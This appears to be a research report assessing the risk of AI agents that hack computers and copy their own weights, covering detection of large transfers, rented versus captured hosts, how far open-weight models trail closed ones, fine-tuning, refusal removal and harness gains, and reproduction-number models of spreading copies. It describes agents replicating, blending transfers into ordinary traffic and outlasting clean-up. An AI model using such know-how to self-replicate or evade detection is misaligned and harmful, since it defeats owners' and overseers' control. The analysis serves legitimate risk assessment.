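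O'Reilly's objection is most convincing for an ordinary office network, where few machines would normally receive 100 gigabytes at once. Palisade's reply is more convincing for a data centre that runs AI models, which is where an agent is most likely to find suitable processors. But those processors are expensive, so their owners have a good reason to track who uses them. Neither side has tested its claim. The Palisade and Toronto tests didn't include security software, so nobody knows which signs would have raised an alarm or how soon.

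### Small and large models

O'Reilly's figure of 100 gigabytes is close to the size of Qwen3.5-122B, but Palisade's most successful open-weight model was less than half that size. The table compares copies of different sizes, and its transfer times assume a one-gigabit-per-second connection with no other traffic.

| What the agent copies | Size | Transfer time | 80-gigabyte processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
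| Harness files only | About 50 kilobytes | Less than a second | None |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 470 gigabytes | About 1 hour | At least 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.5 terabytes | 3.3 hours | 19 |

Copying Qwen3.6-27B would be less conspicuous than O'Reilly's example, since the model is 54 gigabytes, no larger than some video game downloads. An agent could also download a public model from Hugging Face, as some of Palisade's agents did. Defenders would then see traffic from a well-known website instead of a transfer between two of their own machines.

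Smaller models may be easier to detect in some ways. A weaker agent may make more failed attempts, each of which can leave a record. A small model can also take up all the processing power of the computer it runs on. Someone using a gaming PC would probably notice if another program had filled the graphics card's memory, even without security software.

*SOCK* is unusual in scoring stealth, which it measures by the number of events its monitor records and the alerts they trigger. But it limits network traffic to about 10 megabytes by default, and the weights of Qwen3.5-122B are more than 11,000 times that size. Its stealth scores therefore don't show whether an agent could make the kind of transfer O'Reilly described without being detected.

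### Rented and captured machines

Heavy processor use and a large download on a rented machine look much like the activity of any other customer running a model. The hosting company has little reason to object as long as the customer pays and nobody complains. But it can switch the machine off, and its account and payment records can help investigators find the backer. If the agent uses the machine to attack other computers, their owners may report it.

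A copy on a captured machine doesn't require payment or a contract, but it has no legitimate reason to be there. It uses memory and processor time that the owner's programs need, and anyone who investigates the slowdown may find it. The owner might also remove it by accident, for example by reinstalling the operating system or replacing the computer. A copy on a neglected server could last much longer than one on a machine that someone uses every day.

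No hosting company stopped Palisade's chain across four rented machines, which is a little evidence about how these companies respond. But Palisade had rented all the machines itself, so no outside victim could complain, and the whole sequence took less than three hours. The test doesn't show what the companies would have done after a week of attacks on other people's computers.

### Removing the copies

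Defenders who find one copy of an agent still have to deal with any others it has made. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that dividing up networks, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and fixing weaknesses would still block the routes an adaptive worm uses to spread. These measures don't necessarily remove copies that are already running. An isolated machine with its own model could keep running the agent, although the agent could no longer reach new targets.

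The Toronto run with the leaked administrator passwords is perhaps the closest thing to a test of removal. The researchers missed one agent during the clean-up and the worm spread again, even though they had built the worm and controlled the whole network, advantages that most administrators would not have. But the passwords made that run unusually easy for the agents, and cancelling the passwords before the clean-up might have prevented the second outbreak.

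## How far open-weight models trail the closed models that were tested

Closed models hold many of the highest scores in replication tests. Two passed 60% on AISI's RepliBench tasks in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best record in Palisade's test of breaking into computers and copying model weights. These scores become a fair guide to what an open-weight model can do once it has caught up on the abilities the test requires, if it has to do the same task. Most estimates of how long catching up takes are three to seven months. These estimates largely leave out how hard the task is. It is often harder for an open-weight agent, which has to install its own weights instead of a smaller model's.

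### Two ways to calculate a lag

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. An earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

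The "not significantly better" standard is generous to open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated the open model as level with the closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used a simpler method. AISI gave open and closed models the same tests, matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar score, and counted the months between their release dates.

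The two methods can give different answers for the same models. Suppose one closed model appears on 1 January, a better one on 1 March, and an open model equal to the first on 1 May. The lag is four months when measured between release dates, but two months on 1 May by Epoch's method, because the January model was the best available until March. The lag by Epoch's method then grows daily until a better open model appears.

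AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models in cybersecurity even at release. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test must therefore be longer than AISI's headline range of four to seven months.

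That range is narrower than the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models from most of 2025. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to draw out their full abilities. But it warns that its cybersecurity results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. The figures are therefore most useful for the break-in stage of replication, and don't measure how far open models trail at renting a server, installing a model or keeping a copy online.

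### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, a lag of four months, and to GPT-5.2 in overall ability, a lag of six months.

CAISI combined many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

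p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's charts, a model 400 points higher has ten times the odds of success, so it would succeed on the same task about 91% of the time. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. This makes it easy to find an older model at the same level, but it hides any unusual weakness at a particular kind of work.

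The separate scores, in per cent, show how much the gap varies. CAISI ran all four tests with agents.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing code to exploit known weaknesses) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
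| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 scored 6 points below GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 36 points below it on PortBench. High scores leave less room for a gap in points, so odds give a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5's odds of passing a check were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and five times on PortBench.

One likely explanation is that SWE-bench Verified is public and PortBench is not. Epoch suspects that open-model developers tune their models more aggressively for public benchmarks. The forum discussion *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. It also warns that private tests can exaggerate the gap when an outside hosting company runs the open model badly. That does not explain the PortBench result,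 because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers.

### Newer open-weight models

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. On ExploitBench, it scored 32%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's choice on the target, which Kimi K3 achieved in none of the 41 tasks and the leading models achieved in 20 on average.

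Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Japan's AI Safety Institute rated its ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and the closed Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Chance could easily explain a difference that small. Mythos Preview dates from April, so the result implies a lag of about four months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the comparison is unflattering to Anthropic's own model.

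GLM-5.3 is further behind on broader tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind on an index of cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test writing exploits. In a test by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. In a separate Irregular test, many of the model's successes came partly from code it had memorised, which would help less on an unfamiliar machine.

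At the other extreme, Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test in which open models did not trail the closed ones. The security firm A Security used its own four-agent harness and asked models to find weaknesses in web applications built for the test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the weaknesses per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test included no Anthropic models, and it covered only finding weaknesses, which is the first step of a break-in.

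The table compares the published lags, including one from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) and one from Lyptus Research's 291-task study, which The Decoder describes.

| Measured by | What the test covered | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available each day | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
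| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 |
| AISI | A 32-step attack | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Almost 7, and more than 7 |
| Lyptus Research | Length of cybersecurity task | Open models in general | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

All these figures describe the past, and AISI cautions that its own does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Closed models have improved since then. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took over a well-defended simulated network in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, so if the lag stays at six or seven months, an equally capable open model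 would appear in March or April 2027.

### The strongest open models are the hardest to copy

The lags above describe the best open models, which are usually very large. The memory that a model's weights need is the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. For a model with 27 billion parameters:

At 16 bits (2 bytes): 27 billion × 2 = 54 gigabytes

At 4 bits (half a byte): 27 billion × 0.5 = 13.5 gigabytes

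These figures are for the weights alone. The inference software also needs memory for the text the model is processing, and an agent's history of commands and results can be long. The 4-bit version would still leave some room on a 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card, while the 16-bit version needs a data-centre processor or several smaller cards.

The same calculation gives the minimum number of 80-gigabyte processors that larger models need. Kimi K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, comes from TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

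| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Processors | Weights at 4 bits | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 1 | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 244 GB | 4 | 61 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,488 GB | 19 | 372 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 70 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Compressing a model makes it easier to copy but may make it less capable. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and reproduced Z.ai's published results on a science test and a mathematics test, which suggests that halving the model's size did little harm to its performance on them. But both tests consist of separate questions, and a slight increase in errors could matter more to an agent that has to issue hundreds of commands. CAISI did not test a 4-bit version.

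Size also affects how well a closed model's score predicts an open-weight model's ability to copy itself. AISI and CAISI both found that GLM-5.2 resembled Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity tasks, but Opus 4.6 achieved its 81% success rate in Palisade's test when installing the much smaller Qwen3.5-122B. To copy itself at 8 bits, GLM-5.2 would have to move about 744 gigabytes to a machine or group of machines with at least ten 80-gigabyte processors.

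GLM-5.2 could install Qwen3.5-122B instead, and the closed model's 81% success rate might then be a reasonable guess for the first copy. It would not apply to later copies, because the first copy would have the smaller model's abilities, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts.

A longer lag applies to an agent that has to fit on ordinary computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so at that pace a small model would match it around the start of 2027. Anthropic's forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 implies nearly the same date. Both estimates rely on general benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

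### Longer tasks widen the gap

Open models tend to fall further behind when a task has many dependent steps. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on AISI's short tasks and by almost seven on the 32-step attack. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. AISI considers this comparison weaker than the one on short tasks because there are fewer simulated networks than individual tasks.

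Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports a similar pattern in tests by Vals, an AI evaluation company. Across two simulated attacks, a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives, and a restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol achieved about 81%. In the harder attack, where the agent had to go through one company's network to reach another's, the DeepSeek model achieved 21 of 31 objectives (68%) and GPT-6 Sol achieved 27 (87%).

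Replication also involves a long sequence of steps, so the lags of six months or more probably apply to it better than Epoch's four-month lag. A cheap open model can make up some of the difference by trying more often. An attempt with DeepSeek cost Vals $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker could pay for at least five DeepSeek attempts for the price of one with GPT-6 Sol. The extra attempts would help only if failures did not alert anyone.

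### Checking the lag against a replication test

Only Palisade's test had several open and closed models attempt both the break-in and the copying. Its results can show whether models with similar general scores replicate equally well. The table combines these results with Epoch AI's index and leaves out runs in which a model refused.

| Model | Epoch's general index | Working replicas |
|---|---|---|
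| Claude Opus 4 | 143.4 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open, hosted version) | 144.9 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.7 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.3 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.1 | 33% |

Models with higher general scores generally made more replicas, but models with almost the same score could differ greatly. Opus 4.6 succeeded more than twice as often as GPT-5.4 despite a slightly lower general score. Qwen3.5-35B scored about the same as Opus 4 but was much worse at breaking in, though the harness may explain part of that difference. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ran in the same harness, however, so the gap between them suggests that an open model can match a closed model's general score without matching its replication score.

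Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of runs. The first closed model in the test to do at least that well was Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. Palisade published its results in May, so Qwen3.6-27B trailed Opus 4.6 by less than four months.

That estimate is uncertain. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, succeeded in 16% of runs, and the samples are so small that the two models could plausibly be equally good, in which case the lag could be as long as six months. Qwen3.6-27B also had an easier installation than the closed models. Palisade's results are good evidence that a small open-weight model can come within months of closed models on a simple replication task, but they can't distinguish Epoch's four-month lag from a six-month lag.

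## The gap between laboratory results and what fine-tuned open-weight agents can do

Palisade tested its open-weight models as their developers had released them. Anyone who downloads such a model can keep trying to improve its results by retraining the weights, writing a better harness, adding tools or paying for more attempts. The developer can't withdraw the files when somebody finds an improvement. A replication score for the released version is therefore a lower bound on what the model could achieve on the same test with such changes.

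OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release has to cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that this approach is limited because a developer can ask a skilled team to play the attacker but probably can't find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community, whose methods will improve after the release. The developer can forecast those improvements and retest the model as they appear, but retesting can only give a warning about a model that is already public.

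The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a test and its score after developers remove its refusals, train it for the task, improve its harness, or allow it more attempts or computing time. Researchers have measured the effects of all four changes, but mostly on cybersecurity and general agent tasks, so their results apply to replication only indirectly.

### Removing refusals

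The effect of removing refusals is the easiest to predict. If a model refuses in a share r of its runs and succeeds in a share p of the others, its overall success rate is:

(1 − r) × p

Without refusals, the overall success rate should rise to about p, the success rate among runs the model did not refuse, provided that the refused runs would have gone as well. For example, a model that refuses half the time should roughly double its score.

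*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests before the company released the model. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, while its score on a general science test held up. The released model had scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. After training on both compliance and biology, the model beat the human expert baseline. On the cybersecurity tests, however, the original model had never refused, so training it to comply could not improve its scores.

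Refusals also affect some models' replication results more than others'. In Palisade's test, excluding refusals more than doubled Qwen3.5-122B's success rate but did not change Qwen3.6-35B's.

People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, as Wallace and colleagues note, so an attacker may not need to do the training. Any estimate of what open-weight agents can do should assume that they don't refuse.

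### Training for the task

An early attempt to measure the elicitation gap used a closed model, GPT-4. METR (2024) assembled 195 moderately easy agent tasks, including four in which the agent had to keep a process working while another program tried to shut it down. In a simple harness, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded about 5% of the time, compared with 30% for the version OpenAI fine-tuned and released in June 2023. That gain was comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

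METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work. It added tools, adjusted the instructions and had a second model choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, an increase that could be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic improvements are hard to get from a model that has already been competently trained as an agent. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered one kind of training, while someone who holds a model's weights can use any kind they can afford. METR also expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

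Wallace and colleagues had full access to the weights and to OpenAI's own training software. They assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and trained gpt-oss-120b on 264 hacking puzzles by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Its score on professional-level puzzles kept out of its training rose by less than the margin of error. They also tested models on five simulated networks in which an agent had to chain several steps together. Without hints, neither version of gpt-oss nor OpenAI's closed o3 completed any of them.

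In most of its failures, the agent wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or abandoned a promising approach too early, problems that have little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for general agent work, so a few hundred puzzles unsurprisingly did not fix these habits. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was limited and their harness simple. They also didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models they used for comparison, so they probably underestimated what those models could do.

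A result from September 2026 is less reassuring. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) describes how a seven-person team fine-tuned three Qwen models for cybersecurity. Palisade had tested two of them, Qwen3.6-35B and Qwen3.5-122B, in their original form. The team trained the models on 164,269 records of agents working through coding and security tasks, keeping only records whose results it had checked by running them. It obtained some of this material from stronger closed models by getting around their providers' restrictions.

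The three models improved by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym, a benchmark based on known flaws in real software, and by 10.49% on a collection of hacking puzzles. The team reported these gains itself, but one of its models reached tenth place on CyberGym's official leaderboard on 1 September, with a success rate of 63.24%.

The amount and variety of training data may explain why this team succeeded where OpenAI's had gained so little. The type of training probably doesn't explain it, because OpenAI's researchers also trained gpt-oss to imitate successful examples from a stronger model and saw no improvement. The two teams used different models and tests, so their results are only loosely comparable. Still, they illustrate Redwood Research's point that one team's failure to improve a model is weak evidence of what another team will manage a year later.

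In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much an attacker could gain from less than $36 of computing, or eight hours on an H100 processor. They fine-tuned the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 33 of its own successful attempts at puzzles from a high-school competition, then tested it on 36 other puzzles.

They report that the trained model did better, and their charts of success rates support this, but their separate count of failures does not. The original model failed an average of 16.2 puzzles per run, compared with 16.8 after five passes through the training data and 16.6 after ten. The version with ten passes also got stuck repeating itself twice as often. Very cheap training therefore had at most a small effect on this model.

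### Better harnesses

Changing an agent's harness can improve it without any change to the weights. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite their own harnesses after failing. Their team at Fudan includes several of the researchers who ran the university's replication tests.

After each failed attempt, the model analyzed a summary of the attempt to look for the cause. It then revised the agent's general strategy, its rules for using the computer, the way the harness presented results, and a library of reference notes. The system kept several versions at once and developed the most promising ones further, with at most 16 attempts per target.

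The researchers tested four open-weight models (Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-235B) on four sets of tasks, which covered hacking puzzles, simulated break-ins and flaws in real software. The table shows the average results across all 16 combinations of model and task set.

| Harness | Attempts allowed | Average share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and fixed | 1 | 21% |
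| Simple and fixed | 4 | 28% |
| Simple and fixed | 16 | 29% |
| Revised after failures | Up to 16 | 43% |

With the same limit on attempts, revising the harness raised success rates by about 14 percentage points. The gains ranged from 5 points to 39. The largest was for Qwen3-235B on simulated break-ins, where its success rate rose from 24% to 64%, but that set has only 33 tasks, so each task changes the rate by about three points.

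The comparison somewhat favours the revised harness because the model also did a lot of work between attempts, diagnosing failures and writing revisions. The method also adapts the harness to one target at a time, and it requires a clear signal of success and a target that tolerates repeated failures.

Other evidence suggests that a more elaborate harness often makes no difference. METR (2026) compared two commercial coding harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with the simpler ones it uses to measure time horizons. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as much text to work with barely changed its result.

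Both products are designed for a user who occasionally checks the agent's work, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering to do more, though no one was there to reply. A poor choice of harness can even lower a score. In METR's 2024 study, the same model scored noticeably worse with two popular open-source harnesses than with METR's basic one.

These findings are compatible. A general-purpose harness may add little once a model has an adequate way to issue commands and read the results, while a harness built for one kind of job can help a great deal. Someone who wanted an agent to replicate could spend months building a harness for that job, and it might include tools like the Toronto researchers' copying tools. Palisade, by contrast, ran its open-weight models in general-purpose coding harnesses.

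### More attempts and more time

Extra attempts are the simplest way to raise a score, but their value can run out quickly. In the table above, going from one attempt to four adds seven percentage points, and going from four to sixteen adds only about one. If every task had the same 21% chance of success on each independent attempt, sixteen attempts would solve 98% of them:

1 − 0.79^16 ≈ 98%

The actual figure was 29%, so most of the unsolved tasks must have been close to impossible for these agents in their original harness.

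Wei and colleagues found larger gains on their high-school puzzles. Allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the share the agent solved from 58% to 81%. When the model rewrote its instructions after every failure, an average of 6.7 of the 36 puzzles remained unsolved after ten rounds, compared with 7.0 for plain repetition. The paper's headline claim is that under $36 of computing can improve an agent by more than 40%. This increase is relative to the 58% single-attempt rate, so much of it comes from allowing more attempts.

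Longer attempts helped much less on harder puzzles. When the researchers let the agent take 30 turns instead of 10, it solved about 21 of the 36 high-school puzzles instead of 17. On 200 university-level puzzles, the same change raised the average number it solved from about five to seven.

Whether an agent can use extra attempts depends on the environment. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset from those that keep a record of what has happened. Where failures leave a record, as when a company locks an account after several failed logins, only improvements made beforehand help. Among the improvements for which the paper gives failure counts, the most effective was a revised workflow (the order in which the agent plans, acts and checks), which raised the first-attempt success rate from 55% to 63%. The 55% comes from a slightly different set of runs than the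 58% above.

Wallace and colleagues make a similar distinction. Extending a curve well beyond their data, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-funded attacker could afford that many when searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

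### What the laboratory supplies

Each of these gains means that a published score may be too low, but a score can also be too high because the testers made the task easier. Fudan's agents received a login, every machine in the Toronto network had a weakness, and Anthropic's emulated devices accepted commands from anyone. An agent outside the laboratory would have to find or create these conditions.

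Both errors affect the 33% success rate of Qwen3.6-27B in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. That figure combines two stages:

58% gained full control × 57% of those produced a working replica ≈ 33%

Palisade accepts that fine-tuning the model or adapting the harness to it could plausibly raise the success rate. But the agent had an unusually easy target, with a known address, a planted weakness, a suitable processor and no defences.

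Suppose that a share s of the machines an agent tries outside the laboratory are as suitable and as weak as Palisade's, and that it always fails on the others. Its success rate per machine is then:

s × 33% for the agent as tested

s × 100% for an agent that never fails on a suitable machine

Improvement can at most triple the agent's success rate, because the agent already succeeds on about a third of suitable machines. But s, the share of machines that are suitable, could be very small. If it is 1%, the agent as tested succeeds on 0.33% of the machines it tries, and a perfect agent succeeds on only 1%. Improvement could fully make up for the shortage of suitable machines only if at least a third of machines were suitable. Nobody has measured s, but few computers have suitable processors.

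The two errors are also connected, because a better hacking agent could break into machines that the original couldn't. Fine-tuning could therefore increase s as well as the success rate on suitable machines, but it can't add a graphics processor to a machine that has none. The elicitation gap tends to widen over time as people develop better methods for the same weights, while the number of suitable machines depends on what companies buy and how well they protect it.

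Nor does a low success rate per machine mean that an agent is unlikely to succeed eventually. If one machine in a hundred is suitable and the agent tries 1,000, its chance of making at least one copy is:

1 − (1 − 0.0033)^1000 ≈ 96%

This assumes that attempts are independent and that nobody reacts to the failures. On these assumptions, 33% is a hundred times the agent's chance of success on a randomly chosen machine, but far below the chance that a long search will succeed at least once. The figure is best read as the success rate of an unmodified agent on a poorly defended, suitable target. Nobody has the numbers needed to adjust it up for fine-tuning and down for laboratory conditions.

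### Which failures fine-tuning could repair

The failure counts from Wei and colleagues give some idea of which failures different improvements fix. The table shows how many of their 36 high-school puzzles the agent failed, on average, for each reason. The last column counts only puzzles it failed in all ten attempts.

| Reason for failure | Original agent | Fine-tuned (ten passes) | Revised workflow | Ten attempts |
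|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the wrong format | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated the same action | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Submitted wrong answers | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Ran out of context | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Ran out of turns | 7.3 | 6.7 | 9.4 | 2.8 |
| All reasons, including others | 16.2 | 16.6 | 13.4 | 7.0 |

The revised workflow eliminated format errors and nearly eliminated repetition. But more agents then ran out of turns, probably because some that would previously have failed early now failed later. Fixing one fault in a chain of steps often exposes the next, so the number of successful runs rises by less than the number of errors removed.

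Palisade's counts allow a rough estimate of how much similar repairs would improve replication. Qwen3.5-122B started the second agent in only half of the runs in which it gained control. If a better harness had started the agent every time, and the extra runs had gone equally well, the model would have produced 18 replicas instead of nine, raising its success rate from 19% to 38%. This fault looks easy to repair, since ordinary software could start the second agent.

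Qwen3.6-27B's most obvious installation fault is similar. It failed to start the model after the weights had arrived. An owner who knew which model and software the agent would install could prepare it for the usual errors, and inherited notes helped in a similar way in Anthropic's hardware test. Fixing all 11 runs with this fault would raise the success rate from 33% to 56%. Almost all the remaining failures occurred because the agent never found the login details.

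Cybersecurity training of the kind Li and colleagues carried out would mainly help with the earlier stage, gaining control. The benefit to Qwen3.5-122B would be limited, because even if it gained control in every run, it would succeed in only 30% of them unless it also got better at copying itself.

There is much less evidence that fine-tuning can repair failures over long sequences of steps. The gains that Li and colleagues report come from sets of separate tasks. The simulated networks in the study by Wallace and colleagues required a sequence of steps, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss still completed nothing without hints. But gpt-oss dates from 2025, and Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, has since completed AISI's 32-step attack once in ten runs, so training can produce a model that sometimes completes a long sequence. Kimi K3's developer achieved this by training a new and much larger model,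 which costs far more than fine-tuning an existing one.

Fine-tuning teaches an agent from examples, so it should help most with faults that resemble those examples. A hosting company's new sign-up procedure or an unusual server may not resemble any of them. Fan and colleagues offer some evidence that an agent can adapt to an obstacle it meets. In one hacking puzzle that only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved, the first version of their agent wasted its attempt on a dead end, and a version three revisions later solved it in 18 steps. But that agent could start again after each failure and reliably check its answer, and an agent dealing with a real company often can't do either.

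No group appears to have published a replication test of a model fine-tuned for replication. The closest candidates are the versions of Qwen3.6-35B and Qwen3.5-122B that Li and colleagues trained for cybersecurity. Palisade has already tested the original models, so running the fine-tuned versions through the same test would directly measure, for the first time, how much cybersecurity training adds to a model's ability to replicate.

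## From task scores to a population that keeps itself going

A success rate is the chance that one attempt produces a working copy. Whether a population of copies would last also depends on how many attempts each copy makes before it breaks down or someone removes it. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will die out if each copy gets only one attempt, while an agent that succeeds 5% of the time will spread if each copy gets a hundred.

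### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe how well a disease spreads by its reproduction number, the average number of people one patient infects. For a replicating agent, the equivalent is the average number of working copies that each copy makes:

R = attempts per copy over its lifetime × chance of success per attempt

The population grows on average only if R is above one. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of its runs in Palisade's test, so each copy would need about three attempts to replace itself, on machines like Palisade's that have a suitable processor and a weakness that is easy to exploit. If only one machine in a hundred is like that, a copy would have to examine about 300 machines to find three.

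At 45 minutes per machine, the middle of the range in Palisade's test, a copy would need 225 hours, or more than nine days, to examine 300. If it could rule out an unsuitable machine in one minute, it would need much less:

3 × (99 + 45) = 432 minutes ≈ 7 hours

Quick screening would therefore help more than better hacking, since even a perfect success rate would only reduce the nine days to three.

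The success rate may also change from one generation to the next. For Qwen3.5-122B, it fell from 19% at the first hop to 6% at the third. A copy would need about five attempts to replace itself at 19% and about 16 at 6%. In a growing population, most copies are several generations away from the original, so the first-hop rate is too high an estimate for them.

Dividing the number of copies in an experiment by the total number of agents, including the copies, doesn't give R. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, 15 original agents and their descendants made 306 copies, an average of about 0.95 for each of the 321 agents. Any large outbreak from a few originals gives a figure just below one, because every copy has exactly one parent and the newest copies have not yet made any of their own. To measure R, researchers would have to follow early copies until they stopped working, and they didn't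 do this in any of the main tests.

Luck also matters, especially at the start. If the number of new copies each copy makes varies randomly around an average of 1.5 (following a Poisson distribution), a population that starts from one copy still dies out about 42% of the time. Starting from ten copies reduces that to about 0.02%, so a backer who can afford several machines removes most of this risk. An R below one can still do harm. At 0.9, an outbreak from a single copy eventually ends, but it averages ten copies in total.

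### Palisade's simulator

Palisade's public simulator lets users set the number of targets, network speed, duration and success rate. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports one scenario with unlimited targets, in which Opus produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours.

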